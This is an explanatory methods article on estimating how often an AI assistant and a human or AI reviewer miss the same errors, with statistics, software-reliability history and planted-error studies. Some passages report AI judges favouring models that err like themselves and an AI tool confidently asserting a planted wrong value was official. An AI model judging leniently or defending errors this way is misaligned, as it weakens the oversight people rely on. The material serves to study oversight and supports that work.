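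Kappa is also hard to interpret when a checker is very accurate. If one checker misses nothing and the other misses something, kappa is 0, and if neither misses anything, it is undefined. When a study has few items and few misses, bootstrapped samples in which one checker misses nothing become likely, and they pull the estimate down. A kappa near 0 from a small study of an excellent assistant is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer fails independently. The conditional miss rate needs its own interval, whose width depends on how many errors the assistant missed.

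### When two AI models check each other

Error consistency records only whether each answer was right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a more detailed measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), because it compares language models, which choose between several answers and assign a probability to each.

CAPA uses the same formula as kappa but changes both ingredients. Observed agreement becomes the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. For questions with *k* options, expected agreement becomes:

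*p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) ÷ (*k* − 1)

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. The formula divides by *k* − 1 because two models that are both wrong would only sometimes pick the same wrong option.

Suppose two models answer 100 questions with four options each and are always fully confident. They get the same 80 right and the same 20 wrong, but choose the same wrong option on only 10 of the 20. Their error consistency is 1, the maximum. Under CAPA, their observed agreement is 0.90 and their expected agreement is 0.65, which gives a score of 0.71.

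The probabilities matter when models are unsure. If one model gives two options 49% and 51% and another gives them 51% and 49%, their predictions are almost identical, yet error consistency would count one as right and the other as wrong.

CAPA adds little to error consistency when a checker either catches or misses each planted error. It reduces to error consistency when there are two possible outcomes and no probabilities, and human reviewers rarely attach probabilities to their comments. CAPA would be more useful if checkers had to supply corrections, because two checkers who replace a wrong dose with the same new wrong dose fail more similarly than two who replace it with different wrong doses.

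Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 language models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after the correction for chance. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so question difficulty did not seem to be the main reason. The trend was stronger in models with extra training to follow instructions.

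Models can become more similar and still share fewer misses, because better models also miss less. Suppose two models each miss 30% of errors, with a kappa of 0.3. Then 15% of errors get past both, and each model misses 51% of what the other missed. If their successors each miss 10%, with a kappa of 0.5, only 5.5% of errors get past both, even though each model misses a slightly larger share, 55%, of what the other missed.

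Goel and colleagues asked nine models to grade other models' written answers without showing the judges the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers adjusted for the accuracy of the models being graded. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rated a smaller model from its own family as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

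This is a warning for anyone who plans to have an AI reviewer check an AI assistant's work. But the evidence comes from multiple-choice tests and from models that existed by early 2025. Goel and colleagues also acknowledge that their findings are correlational and don't show that similarity causes lenient marking.

### Why checkers who never communicate fail together

The earlier example with easy and hard errors showed that two checkers can share misses without any contact. The general rule is:

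joint miss rate = assistant's average miss rate × reviewer's average miss rate + covariance of difficulty

Difficulty is again the chance that a given checker misses a given error. Each error's difficulty for the assistant lies some amount above or below the assistant's average, and its difficulty for the reviewer lies some amount above or below the reviewer's average. The covariance is the product of these two differences, averaged over all errors.

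Suppose that each checker misses half of the errors 5% of the time and the other half 50% of the time, and that they fail independently within each half. Each checker's average miss rate is 27.5%, so multiplying the two averages gives a joint miss rate of 7.6%. The true joint rate is the average of 0.05² and 0.5², which is 12.6%. The difference of 5 percentage points is the covariance. The conditional miss rate is 12.6 ÷ 27.5, or 46%, and kappa is 0.25. Kappa would also be 0.25 if one checker copied a quarter of the other's results, but here the correlation arises without copying because half of the errors are harder to catch.

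This theory grew out of a debate about software for aircraft and other critical systems. In N-version programming, separate teams write their own versions of the same program, and a computer runs them all and uses the majority answer. Supporters expected the versions to fail independently, as separate pieces of hardware often do.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) examined whether separately written programs fail independently in a report for NASA, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They imagined a large population of programmers and asked, for each possible input, what proportion would write a program that fails on it. They proved that programs by randomly chosen programmers fail independently, on average, only if that proportion is the same for practically every input, which they thought unlikely in most applications.

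Their illustration uses two coins. Each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another. If someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins under it, each coin lands tails half the time overall. Both land tails 26% of the time (the average of 0.4² and 0.6²), rather than the 25% expected if the tosses were independent. The difference arises because the coins share the condition, even though neither coin influences the other.

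The gap is small for the coins because 40% and 60% are close. Its size depends on how much difficulty varies, not on how high the difficulty is. Eckhardt and Lee made up a more realistic case in which no programmer fails on about 99% of inputs and up to 10% of programmers fail on the rest. Getting the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion would take five versions if they failed independently, but it takes seventeen under their model.

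They also showed that adding versions can do harm. If more than half of all programmers would fail on some input, a larger vote makes the wrong answer more likely to win. The same applies to AI agents that vote on whether to report an error. If each of three agents independently has a 60% chance of missing an error, the majority misses it 65% of the time, and that figure approaches 100% as more agents join. If the team instead reports everything that any agent flags, the three miss the error only 22% of the time but raise more false alarms.

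### A test with 27 programs

Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies between inputs. Knight and Leveson (1986) ran the best-known experiment on the question, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine to write programs for a hypothetical missile-defence system that would decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not to discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the study.

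Knight and Leveson ran 27 student-written programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests. Six of the students' programs never failed, and all but four succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests.

Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently at the observed rates, this would have happened on about 126 tests. On two tests, eight of the 27 programs failed at once.

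Pairs varied widely in how often they failed together. One program from Virginia failed on 323 tests, and one from Irvine failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed on fewer than one test in a thousand overall, so its average reliability did not reveal the overlap. Kappa for the pair is only 0.51, because the Irvine program also failed on 613 other tests and the cap applies. Another Irvine program failed on 260 tests, but never on the same test as any program from Virginia. An organisation choosing a second checker would want to know which kind of pair it has.

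The shared mistakes were subtle. Four student programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot one of the possible arrangements when testing whether three points lie on a straight line. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, they gave similar answers, as a theory of shared difficulty would predict.

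Another possible explanation, from Knight and Leveson, is that compilers and tests remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. An assistant that checks work before a person does could have the same effect.

The experiment covered only one problem, the programs were at most about 1,000 lines long, and most of the programmers had less than a year of work experience. It refutes independence for these programs but doesn't show how strong the dependence would be in others. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it.

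*When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* (Salako and Strigini, 2013) observes that an average pair of the experiment's programs failed together far more often than independence predicts, but still far less often than an average program failed alone, so the experiment does not show that a second version is worthless. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with many versions of a program now that language models have cut the cost of writing them.

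### Different methods and shared influences

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every version comes from the same kind of process. The covariance is then a variance, which can't be negative, so independence is the best average result possible. Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extended the theory to teams that use different methods, for which the covariance can be negative.

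A person and an AI model use different methods, which gives some reason to hope that they miss different errors but doesn't guarantee it. Salako and Strigini give the example of developers who work in complete isolation but can have the same blind spots because they went to similar schools and used the same reference books. A language model that learned from the textbooks a reviewer studied could share some of the reviewer's blind spots.

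Salako and Strigini also consider teams that are not fully isolated, for instance because both receive the same correction to the specification. Their failures can then be dependent even on a single input, so the formula needs another covariance term.

Aided review creates this kind of dependence because the reviewer reads what the assistant wrote. Suppose the assistant and an unaided reviewer independently miss an error half the time each, so both miss it 25% of the time. A reviewer who sees the assistant's output might miss the error 10% of the time if the assistant flagged it and 60% of the time if it did not. The reviewer's miss rate then falls from 50% to 35%, but the rate at which both miss the error rises from 25% to 30%. Sorting errors by difficulty and multiplying the two miss rates within each group would not reveal this.

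## How many planted errors does a usable estimate need?

In the 200-error example with many shared misses, the reviewer missed 30 of the 40 errors that the assistant had missed, a conditional miss rate of 75%. The other 160 errors don't count toward this rate because the assistant caught them. A more precise estimate requires more of the assistant's misses, which become rarer as assistants improve. Collecting 100 misses takes about 500 planted errors if the assistant misses 20% of them, and about 5,000 if it misses 2%.

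### The margin of error

Sampling luck alone could move the 75% up or down, and a confidence interval shows by how much. A good choice here is the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927. If the reviewer misses *x* of the assistant's *n* misses, and *p* is *x*/*n*, the interval is:

(*x* + *z*²/2) ÷ (*n* + *z*²) ± [*z*√*n* ÷ (*n* + *z*²)] × √(*p*(1 − *p*) + *z*²/(4*n*))

For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. With 30 of 40, the formula gives 0.73 ± 0.13, or about 60% to 86%. With 300 of 400, it gives about 71% to 79%, so ten times as many misses cut the margin to roughly a third.

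| Assistant's misses | Interval if the reviewer misses 75% of them | Errors to plant if the assistant misses 20% | Errors to plant if the assistant misses 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 53% to 89% | 100 | 1,000 |
| 40 | 60% to 86% | 200 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 66% to 82% | 500 | 5,000 |
| 400 | 71% to 79% | 2,000 | 20,000 |

The number needed depends on the decision being made. Forty errors that the assistant missed are plenty to show that this reviewer misses such errors at a higher rate than the 30% for errors in general, but too few to tell whether the true rate is 65% or 85%. Comparing aided and unaided review takes more data. A study needs about 390 independent judgements in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the conditional miss rate from 50% to 60%.

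Many textbooks teach a simpler interval, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), but it performs badly in small samples. If a reviewer catches all ten of an assistant's misses, the textbook interval for the share the reviewer missed runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. The Wilson interval runs from 0% to 28%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that with 40 observations and a true rate of 50%, the textbook 95% interval contains the true rate only 91.9% of the time. For samples of 40 or fewer, they recommend the Wilson interval or the similar Jeffreys interval.

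The joint miss rate is easier to estimate precisely because every planted error counts towards it. Suppose a very good assistant misses 20 of 1,000 errors and the reviewer misses 15 of those. The interval for the conditional miss rate runs from 53% to 89%, while the joint miss rate is 1.5%, with an interval of 0.9% to 2.5%. The joint rate may be enough for an organisation that only wants to know how many errors get through, but it is much less informative about how well the reviewer catches what the assistant misses.

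### Giving people mainly the assistant's misses

Running an assistant on 2,000 errors costs little compared with paying experts to look for them. Experimenters can therefore save money by running the assistant on everything first, then giving people the errors it missed and a sample of the other items. If the assistant misses 5%, or 100 errors, the experimenter might add 100 of the 1,900 errors it caught and 100 clean items, so that each reviewer checks 300 items instead of more than 2,000. Breast-screening researchers have used a set of X-rays enriched in this way with machine misses.

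Some results then need reweighting. Suppose the reviewer misses 60 of the 100 errors that the assistant missed and 20 of the 100 that it caught. The conditional miss rate is 60% and needs no reweighting. The reviewer's overall miss rate is 0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 20%, or 22%. The unweighted figure, 80 out of 200 or 40%, is too high because errors the assistant caught make up only half of the sample but 95% of the original set. Kappa needs the same reweighting, but the odds ratio has the advantage of being 6 with or without it.

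The caught errors and clean items keep the task close to ordinary work, which matters because people search differently when errors are common. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 cancer cases and 50 cancer-free ones to the daily work of a breast-screening service over nine months, slowly enough to keep cancers about as rare as usual. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in one session and missed a much smaller percentage of the cancers than the service's radiologists had in daily work. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports the same pattern in a laboratory experiment, where people missed 7% of targets when half of the trials contained one, 16% when 10% did and 30% when 1% did.

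Two-thirds of the items in the 300-item design contain an error, so its reviewers will probably miss fewer errors than they would at work. If one item in ten normally contains an error, restoring the normal mix would raise the total to 20,000 items: the 100 missed errors, 1,900 caught errors and 18,000 clean items. Medical researchers usually accept some increase in the share of diseased cases. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study from Singapore, used equal numbers of cancers and other cases. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance from the US medical regulator on tools that mark suspicious areas of scans, accepts that a test in real clinics may be impractical when a disease is very rare. A planted-error study could at least give a few reviewers the normal mix and measure how much their miss rate differs.

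Enriching the sample with errors the assistant missed can also change how reviewers behave when they see its output. In this example, the assistant catches 95% of errors in the full set but only half of those in the sample. Reviewers may notice how much it misses, stop trusting it and search harder than they would at work. An aided study may therefore need to include several errors the assistant caught for every one it missed.

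### When the assistant missed an error by luck

Choosing errors that the assistant missed is risky if it would catch some of them on another try. In the single-author preprint *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) tested AI code review on eight files with planted defects. Three versions of Kwon's tool used identical stored instructions for the first pass, and each version attempted each file three times. Their first passes found the planted defect in 14, 15 and 20 of 24 attempts. Kwon could not confirm that the model version and settings were the same throughout, so chance may not explain the whole difference.

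Suppose that out of 1,000 planted errors, an assistant always misses 100, misses another 200 half the time and always catches the rest. One run misses about 200 errors, half of them by chance. If the experimenter picks those 200 for an aided study but runs the assistant again for the reviewers, the new run will catch about 50 of them. The reviewers will then see correct flags on errors that the study lists as missed. The experimenter can avoid this by saving the first run's output and showing it to the reviewers.

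Using only errors that the assistant missed in each of several runs would also reduce the problem. But the resulting rate can be too pessimistic for an organisation that runs the assistant once, as the earlier example with three runs showed.

### Ten reviewers and the same 40 errors

Hiring more reviewers doesn't fully make up for having few errors. If ten people each check the 40 errors that the assistant missed, the study has 400 judgements but still only 40 errors. Reviewers tend to agree on each error because some errors are harder to catch than others. In the extreme case, all ten reviewers miss the same 30 and catch the same 10. The last nine reviewers then add no information about how often people would miss other errors, and the confidence interval for the miss rate is still 60% to 86%, not the 71% to 79% that 400 separate errors would give.

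Real data fall somewhere in between. A standard correction divides the number of judgements by 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*, where *k* is the number of reviewers per error and *ρ* is the correlation between two reviewers' results on the same error. With ten reviewers and a correlation of 0.3, the 400 judgements count as about 108 independent ones, and the interval is about 66% to 82%. Adding reviewers for the same 40 errors could never raise that number above 40 ÷ 0.3, or about 133, which would narrow the interval only to 67% to 82%. *Power contours* (2019), a paper on sample size in psychology, explains that when everyone sees the same items, the number of items and the variation between them limit a study's power, however many people take part.

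Kwon's study shows how much this can change a result. No people took part, but the repeated attempts at each file raise the same problem. Across eight files, a version of the tool that checked the code twice found the defect in 22 of 24 attempts, compared with 14 of 24 for a version that checked it once. An ordinary test treats the attempts as independent and gives a p-value of 0.017, meaning that a gap this large would be rare if the versions were equally good. But the versions differed on only five files. The two-pass version did better on all five, and if neither version were better, all five differences would favour the same version with probability 2 × (½)⁵, or 0.0625, which is above the usual 0.05 cut-off. For another comparison, analysing the results by file instead of by attempt raised the p-value from 0.019 to 0.109.

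More attempts at the same files would have helped little, because a given version usually succeeded on all three attempts at a file or failed on all three. Kwon calculated that the next study would need about 12 to 25 files, depending on how often one version beats the other.

Errors planted in the same document can also resemble one another because they share a subject and a writing style. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports 4,084 verdicts on whether AI reviewers found specific planted errors, but those verdicts come from only 90 altered copies of papers. An analysis of such data should also group the verdicts by paper.

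### Models that allow for both people and errors

A mixed-effects model handles the overlap by giving each reviewer and each error a term of its own. For the errors that the assistant missed, it could be:

log-odds that reviewer *i* misses error *j* = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × aided + *r*ᵢ + *e*ⱼ

Here "aided" is 1 if the reviewer saw the assistant's output and 0 otherwise, so *b*₁ measures the effect of seeing it. The term *r*ᵢ is higher for a reviewer who misses more than most, and *e*ⱼ is higher for an error that people find harder than most. The model treats both as random draws from larger populations, so the result can extend to other reviewers and other errors of the same sort. *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026) used a similar model, with terms for participant and question, to compare how well people answered questions with help from AI models of different sizes.

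Ignoring the variation among planted errors makes an estimate look more precise than it is, and adding reviewers makes the problem worse. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, simulated brain-imaging experiments in which the items varied moderately. Allowing for that variation reduced the standardised effect, which is the estimated effect relative to its uncertainty, by 17% with 16 participants and 64 items, and by 67% with 64 participants and 16 items. According to *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019), the false-positive rate of an analysis that ignores this variation can approach 100% as the number of participants grows.

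The term *b*₀ describes an average reviewer facing an average error, so it does not give the average miss rate directly. If the model predicts a 75% miss rate in that case, and *r* and *e* each have a standard deviation of 1, the miss rate averaged over all reviewers and errors is about 70%. Researchers should report this average as the conditional miss rate.

Resampling is an alternative that needs fewer assumptions. The bootstrap for kappa resampled only the errors, but this one resamples both reviewers and errors. The computer separately draws reviewers and errors at random with replacement, then recalculates the conditional miss rate from those reviewers' judgements of those errors. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. This works poorly with three or four reviewers, because the resamples keep reusing the same few people. Radiologists have faced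 the same problem for years, and *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* describes software for planning studies whose results should carry over to both new readers and new cases.

Giving each reviewer different errors is often better. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021), which examined how people rate automatic summaries, found that studies can gain power by collecting one judgement per summary instead of several. If each of the ten reviewers checks a different 40 of the errors the assistant missed, the study has 400 judgements on 400 errors. That requires ten times as many planted errors as giving everyone the same 40, but they are easier to produce now that AI models can write them. A study still needs enough reviewers, because power dropped sharply in the same paper's simulations when only a few people did all the judging. The Singapore study, which used 17 readers,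 cites advice to use at least four and preferably more.

### The cost of separate results for each kind of error

Reporting a separate rate for each kind of error divides the assistant's misses into even smaller groups. If the 40 misses split evenly among five kinds, each rate is based on only eight errors. A reviewer who misses six of the eight has a miss rate of 75%, with an interval of 41% to 93%. That is too wide to help readers who want to reweight the results for their own mix of errors.

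The FDA guidance requires test sets for such tools to contain enough cases from each important subgroup to calculate a separate estimate and interval for it. A planted-error study should likewise set a target number of assistant misses for each kind of error. If the target is 100, a kind that the assistant misses 40% of the time needs about 250 planted errors, while a kind that it misses 5% of the time needs about 2,000. The experimenter should therefore plant more of the errors that the assistant rarely misses.

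If that is impractical, the experimenter can use fewer, broader kinds of error, chosen before seeing the results. A mixed-effects model can also include a random term for kind, which pulls the estimates for kinds with few errors towards the overall average. This makes the estimates more stable but can hide a kind that really is unusual.

### What an audit of 1,000 cases can show

A study that relies on natural errors needs even more cases to reach a usable estimate, because most cases contain no errors. Amoei and colleagues propose a hospital audit that uses the hospital's own cases, for which evaluators have established the right answer, and plants no errors.

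In the worked example, a hospital audits 1,000 cases. Only the clinician is wrong on 8.0% of them, only the model on 6.0%, and both on 1.5%, so the clinician's total error rate is 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.095 × 0.075, or 0.71%, of cases. The observed 1.5% (Wilson interval 0.9% to 2.5%) is 2.1 times as high.

Only 75 of the 1,000 cases count toward the conditional miss rate, because the model got the rest right. The clinician was wrong on 15 of the 75, or 20%, with an interval of about 13% to 30%. That is about twice the clinician's overall rate of 9.5%.

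Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might reject a model if the shared-error rate is more than 1.2 times the rate expected under independence. In the example, that limit is 0.855%, and the model fails because the whole interval lies above it. When an interval spans the limit, the audit is too small to decide, and the hospital must examine more cases or restrict where it uses the model.

The same rule makes it very hard for a good model to pass. Amoei and colleagues calculate that at these error rates, a clinician and a model with fully independent errors would pass only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases and 60% of audits of 20,000. To pass, the entire interval has to lie below 0.855%. That allows at most two shared errors in 1,000 cases, but independent errors would produce seven on average. In 20,000 cases it allows 145, just above the expected 142 or 143. More than 95% of the 1,000-case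 audits would end without a decision. Raising the chance of passing to 80% would take about 31,000 cases. These figures are slightly optimistic because they treat the 0.855% limit as known, whereas a real hospital would have to estimate it from the same cases.

Planting errors reduces the number of cases needed because it makes misses common. If the assistant misses 20% of errors and the reviewer 30%, as in the first example with independent misses, about 2,200 planted errors would give the pair the same 60% chance of passing. A hospital would also need far fewer cases if it could tolerate twice the independent rate instead of 1.2 times.

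The example is hypothetical. Amoei and colleagues know of no published four-cell breakdown for unaided clinicians and a fixed version of a language model on the cases of a hospital about to use it. They also want a stricter limit for cases where a mistake could do serious harm, which have the least data. If 1% of cases involve such harm, an audit of 1,000 will contain about ten of them. They call this a minimum for detecting such events, not a basis for estimating them precisely.

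## Do assistants and unaided people miss the same errors?

The best AI tools for reviewing scientific papers catch about 70% of the errors that researchers plant in them. It is harder to establish whether an unaided person would catch the other 30%, because recent planted-error tests tend to leave people out, and comparisons of people and AI tend to use natural errors, for which nobody has a complete list.

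### What current assistants miss

Litvak drew the 100 errors in psychology papers from a list of 62 types and ran the papers through eleven AI systems and settings in 2026. The best, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 errors, while the weakest, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Pooling every system's comments brought the total to 93.

The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions. For one of them, Litvak removed a paper's statements about preregistration (publishing the analysis plan in advance) and about having reported every measure and exclusion. Without those statements, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published the most favorable one. Litvak had started deleting text because the errors in the first version of the test were too easy for the models.

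The eleven systems missed the same errors more often than they would have by chance. If they had failed independently, all eleven would have missed about 1 error in 6,500, but they missed 7 in 100. Some of the systems are versions of the same model, which explains part of the overlap, and the deletions seem to have been hard for all of them. Litvak stresses that the systems complement one another, and the others did catch 22 of the 29 errors that the best one missed.

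*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in eight other fields, from econometrics to genomics. The best system combined GPT-5.5 with OpenAIReview, a program that reads a paper passage by passage and keeps a running summary. It caught 71.6% of the planted errors in 24 papers. Six models, including GPT-5.5, together caught 83.3%, so the other five all missed 59% of the errors that GPT-5.5 missed. If the models had failed independently, the other five would all have missed only about 2% of those errors.

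Some of the errors that no model found may not be errors. When Nguyen and colleagues examined 40 of their planted errors by hand, they judged 33 valid, five ambiguous and two not errors.

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) planted 90 mistakes in copies of five machine-learning papers they had helped write. Their GPT-5 checker caught an average of 60% of the mistakes over three runs. Both studies break the results down by kind of error.

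| Study | Kind of planted error | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Flawed experiment or analysis | 85.2% |
| | False claim | 83.3% |
| | Faulty reasoning | 70.0% |
| | Small change to an equation or number | 47.3% |
| Bianchi and colleagues | Formula or derivation | 66.7% |
| | Table or figure | 61.9% |
| | Explanation or definition in the text | 55.9% |
| | Cross-reference | 53.8% |

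Mathematical errors were caught least often in one study and most often in the other. The categories differ, since an altered plus sign is not the same kind of error as a broken derivation. Bianchi and colleagues also had only 90 errors across four kinds, too few to rank them. The gap between kinds is much larger in the other study, but the errors that its hand check found doubtful were concentrated among changed numbers and empirical claims, which may have lowered the catch rates for those kinds.

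What an assistant misses also depends on the software around the model. When asked to review the whole paper in a single request, GPT-5.5 caught 59.8% of the errors Nguyen and colleagues planted. Adding OpenAIReview raised the catch rate by 10 to 18 points for errors in claims, reasoning and experiments, but by less than 2 points for small changes to equations and numbers. Reviewer3 caught only 26.5%, which Nguyen and colleagues think is because it reports only a few high-priority comments per paper. Some of its misses could be errors it found but didn't report.

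Catching other errors requires knowledge that a model lacks. In small experiments for *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) planted bugs that break specialist rules and gave each program to four AI tools five times. None of the tools ever noticed code that broke a medical billing rule about which diagnosis codes may come first. Another program swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Claude asserted in all five runs that the swapped values were the official rule, while Gemini caught the swap every time. That experiment had five bugs, so the results are only suggestive, as Zietsman acknowledges. But they show that a tool can confidently defend an error it missed, which may be worse for the reviewer than silence.

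The most detailed evidence on omissions comes from medicine, where AI "scribes" draft clinical notes from recorded consultations. A common check is to have another language model compare the note with the transcript. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this check on 500 flawed notes, each paired with an accurate version. Of these, 298 flawed notes were missing a fact, and the other 202 contained something added or altered.

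The model scored each version without seeing the other. Fox and colleagues tried eight ways of asking for the score. When the error was an addition or alteration, the model gave the flawed version the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. For omissions, the range was 50% to 63%. Guessing would give 50%.

Their explanation is that a question such as "is anything missing?" gives the model nothing to check. They got better results by having a model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. One version flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the accurate notes. Another flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, respectively. Both missed most omissions, and neither worked when the omitted fact also appeared elsewhere in the note.

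Most of these figures come from models that had to answer without reasoning first, a limit Fox and colleagues chose to match common budgets. A Gemini model showed the same gap between omissions and other errors, but with one set of instructions it flagged about a fifth of the notes with omissions and raised few false alarms.

None of these five studies measured how many of the planted errors people would catch. People checked samples of the errors or confirmed what the AI had flagged, but they did not search the same material from scratch. The studies therefore show how often the assistant missed errors, but not how often people would miss those same errors. OpenAI's CriticGPT study did have people look for errors, but it did not publish how many of the errors they missed were also missed by the AI.

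### Do people and AI comment on different things?

Programmers who use AI agents often write them a file of standing instructions, such as which commands to run. Someone has to review these instructions because no automatic test can determine whether they are true or necessary. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) examined 2,870 proposed code changes on GitHub that included such files. The errors occurred naturally rather than being planted, and a "miss" was a concern raised by human reviewers but not AI reviewers, or the reverse.

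In 139 of these changes, AI had written an instruction file and both a person and an AI tool had reviewed the change. In 109 of them (78%), a person raised at least one substantive concern that the AI tool had missed.

The 78% counts every change in which the tool missed at least one concern, so it is not a miss rate for errors. It also leaves out concerns that only the tool raised and problems that nobody mentioned. The people may also have had help from the tool, because later reviewers on GitHub can usually see earlier comments. Reviewers who had read the tool's comments would have little reason to repeat them, which would make people and AI look more different than they are.

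People and the AI tools raised very different kinds of concern. Missing rules, commands or prerequisites accounted for 24.6% of people's comments and 5.4% of the AI tools' comments. Spelling, formatting and layout accounted for 2.8% of people's comments and 19.0% of the AI tools'. One person pointed out that the instructions described a folder that did not exist in the project.

Yang and colleagues then tested whether AI could find such problems when asked directly. They gave three coding agents the full project and compared their reviews with 1,912 concerns that people had raised. The agents recovered between 1.3% and 3.9% of the concerns, and all three together recovered 6.9%. Among concerns whose outcome was known, programmers had acted on 71% of those that all three agents missed, compared with 55% of those that at least one agent raised.

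But the test had no human participants, so it can't show how many of those concerns a second person would have raised. Reviewers of the same work often disagree about what to mention.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for scientific papers. The study used 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals that publish their referees' reports. Agents based on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro reviewed the original manuscripts, each making at most five criticisms per manuscript. Forty-five scientists then spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms, with no complete list of errors to check them against because none existed. To measure overlap, the study counted a criticism as covered if another reviewer made the same point about the same part of the paper. A language model did this matching and agreed with human judgement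 on 92.7% of a test set.

One AI agent covered 27% of a referee's criticisms, and another referee covered 26%. By this measure, an AI agent differs from a referee about as much as two referees differ from each other, so the low overlap between people and AI is not by itself evidence of blind spots specific to either.

However, the agents reached that coverage with shorter lists than the referees, who averaged nearly nine criticisms. The agents were also better at finding the criticisms that mattered. One agent covered 36% of the referees' criticisms that the scientists rated correct, significant and well supported, and three agents together covered 59%.

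Agents commented on the same part of the paper as a referee's criticism 64% of the time, compared with 44% for a second referee, but the agents often made a different point. A planted-error study that gave credit for location alone would therefore make the agents look much closer to the referees than one that required a correct explanation.

Two criticisms of the same paper also matched more often when they came from different agents (21% of the time) than from different referees (about 3%). List length exaggerates this gap, because longer lists create many more pairs that don't match. The gap still suggests that a second AI agent adds less variety than a second person.

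Nguyen and colleagues also compared AI comments with referees' reports on 70 real machine-learning papers with no planted errors. On average, about 7 paragraphs per paper drew comments from both the referees and the three AI systems, 9 from the referees alone, and 15 from the AI systems alone. The figures support the study's claim that people focus on broad judgements, but not its claim that AI focuses on technical detail. Referees wrote 39% of all comments and 80% of those about the whole paper, such as its novelty. They wrote between 32% and 39% of the comments in the other, technical categories, so they were only slightly under-represented there.

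AI tools can also catch errors that authors and referees have missed. Bianchi and colleagues ran their checker on 2,500 published machine-learning papers, and it reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. People examined 316 of these reported mistakes, from 60 papers, and confirmed 263, including 86 that they considered potentially substantive. But the sample leaves out any natural errors that the checker also missed.

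None of these comparisons can distinguish errors that a reviewer overlooked from errors that the reviewer chose not to report. A referee who doesn't mention a wrong cross-reference may have considered it too minor, and so may an agent that can make only five criticisms. Open-ended reviews therefore overstate how often people and AI overlook different errors. Tests that make everyone answer the same question about every case avoid this problem.

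### Cases that are hard for both

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared 40,762 answers from physicians with those of five language models from around 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The 2,133 written cases came from an online platform where physicians practise diagnosis, and experts had vetted the correct answer to each. Nobody planted errors in the cases. An answer could list several possible diagnoses and counted as a miss only if none of them was correct.

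The models missed between 34% and 54% of diagnoses, and physicians working without them missed 49% on average. When a model missed a diagnosis, individual physicians still gave the correct one 30% to 38% of the time, and Zöller and colleagues emphasise how valuable this is. But physicians therefore missed 62% to 70% of the cases the models missed, well above their 49% average.

For the model with the fewest misses, the published percentages imply roughly the following table for every 100 cases.

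| | Physician gives diagnosis | Physician misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model gives diagnosis | 41 | 25 | 66 |
| Model misses it | 10 | 24 | 34 |
| Total | 51 | 49 | 100 |

A physician misses about 70% of the diagnoses that this model missed, but only 38% of those it gave. Both miss the diagnosis in 24% of cases, compared with the 17% expected if their misses were independent. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is about 0.3. The physicians never saw the model's answers, so the excess arises because the same cases tend to be hard for both.

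The weakest model missed 54% of diagnoses, and physicians missed 62% of the ones it missed, for a joint miss rate of about 34%. The best model lowered the joint rate to 24%, but the diagnoses it missed were harder, so physicians caught a smaller share of them.

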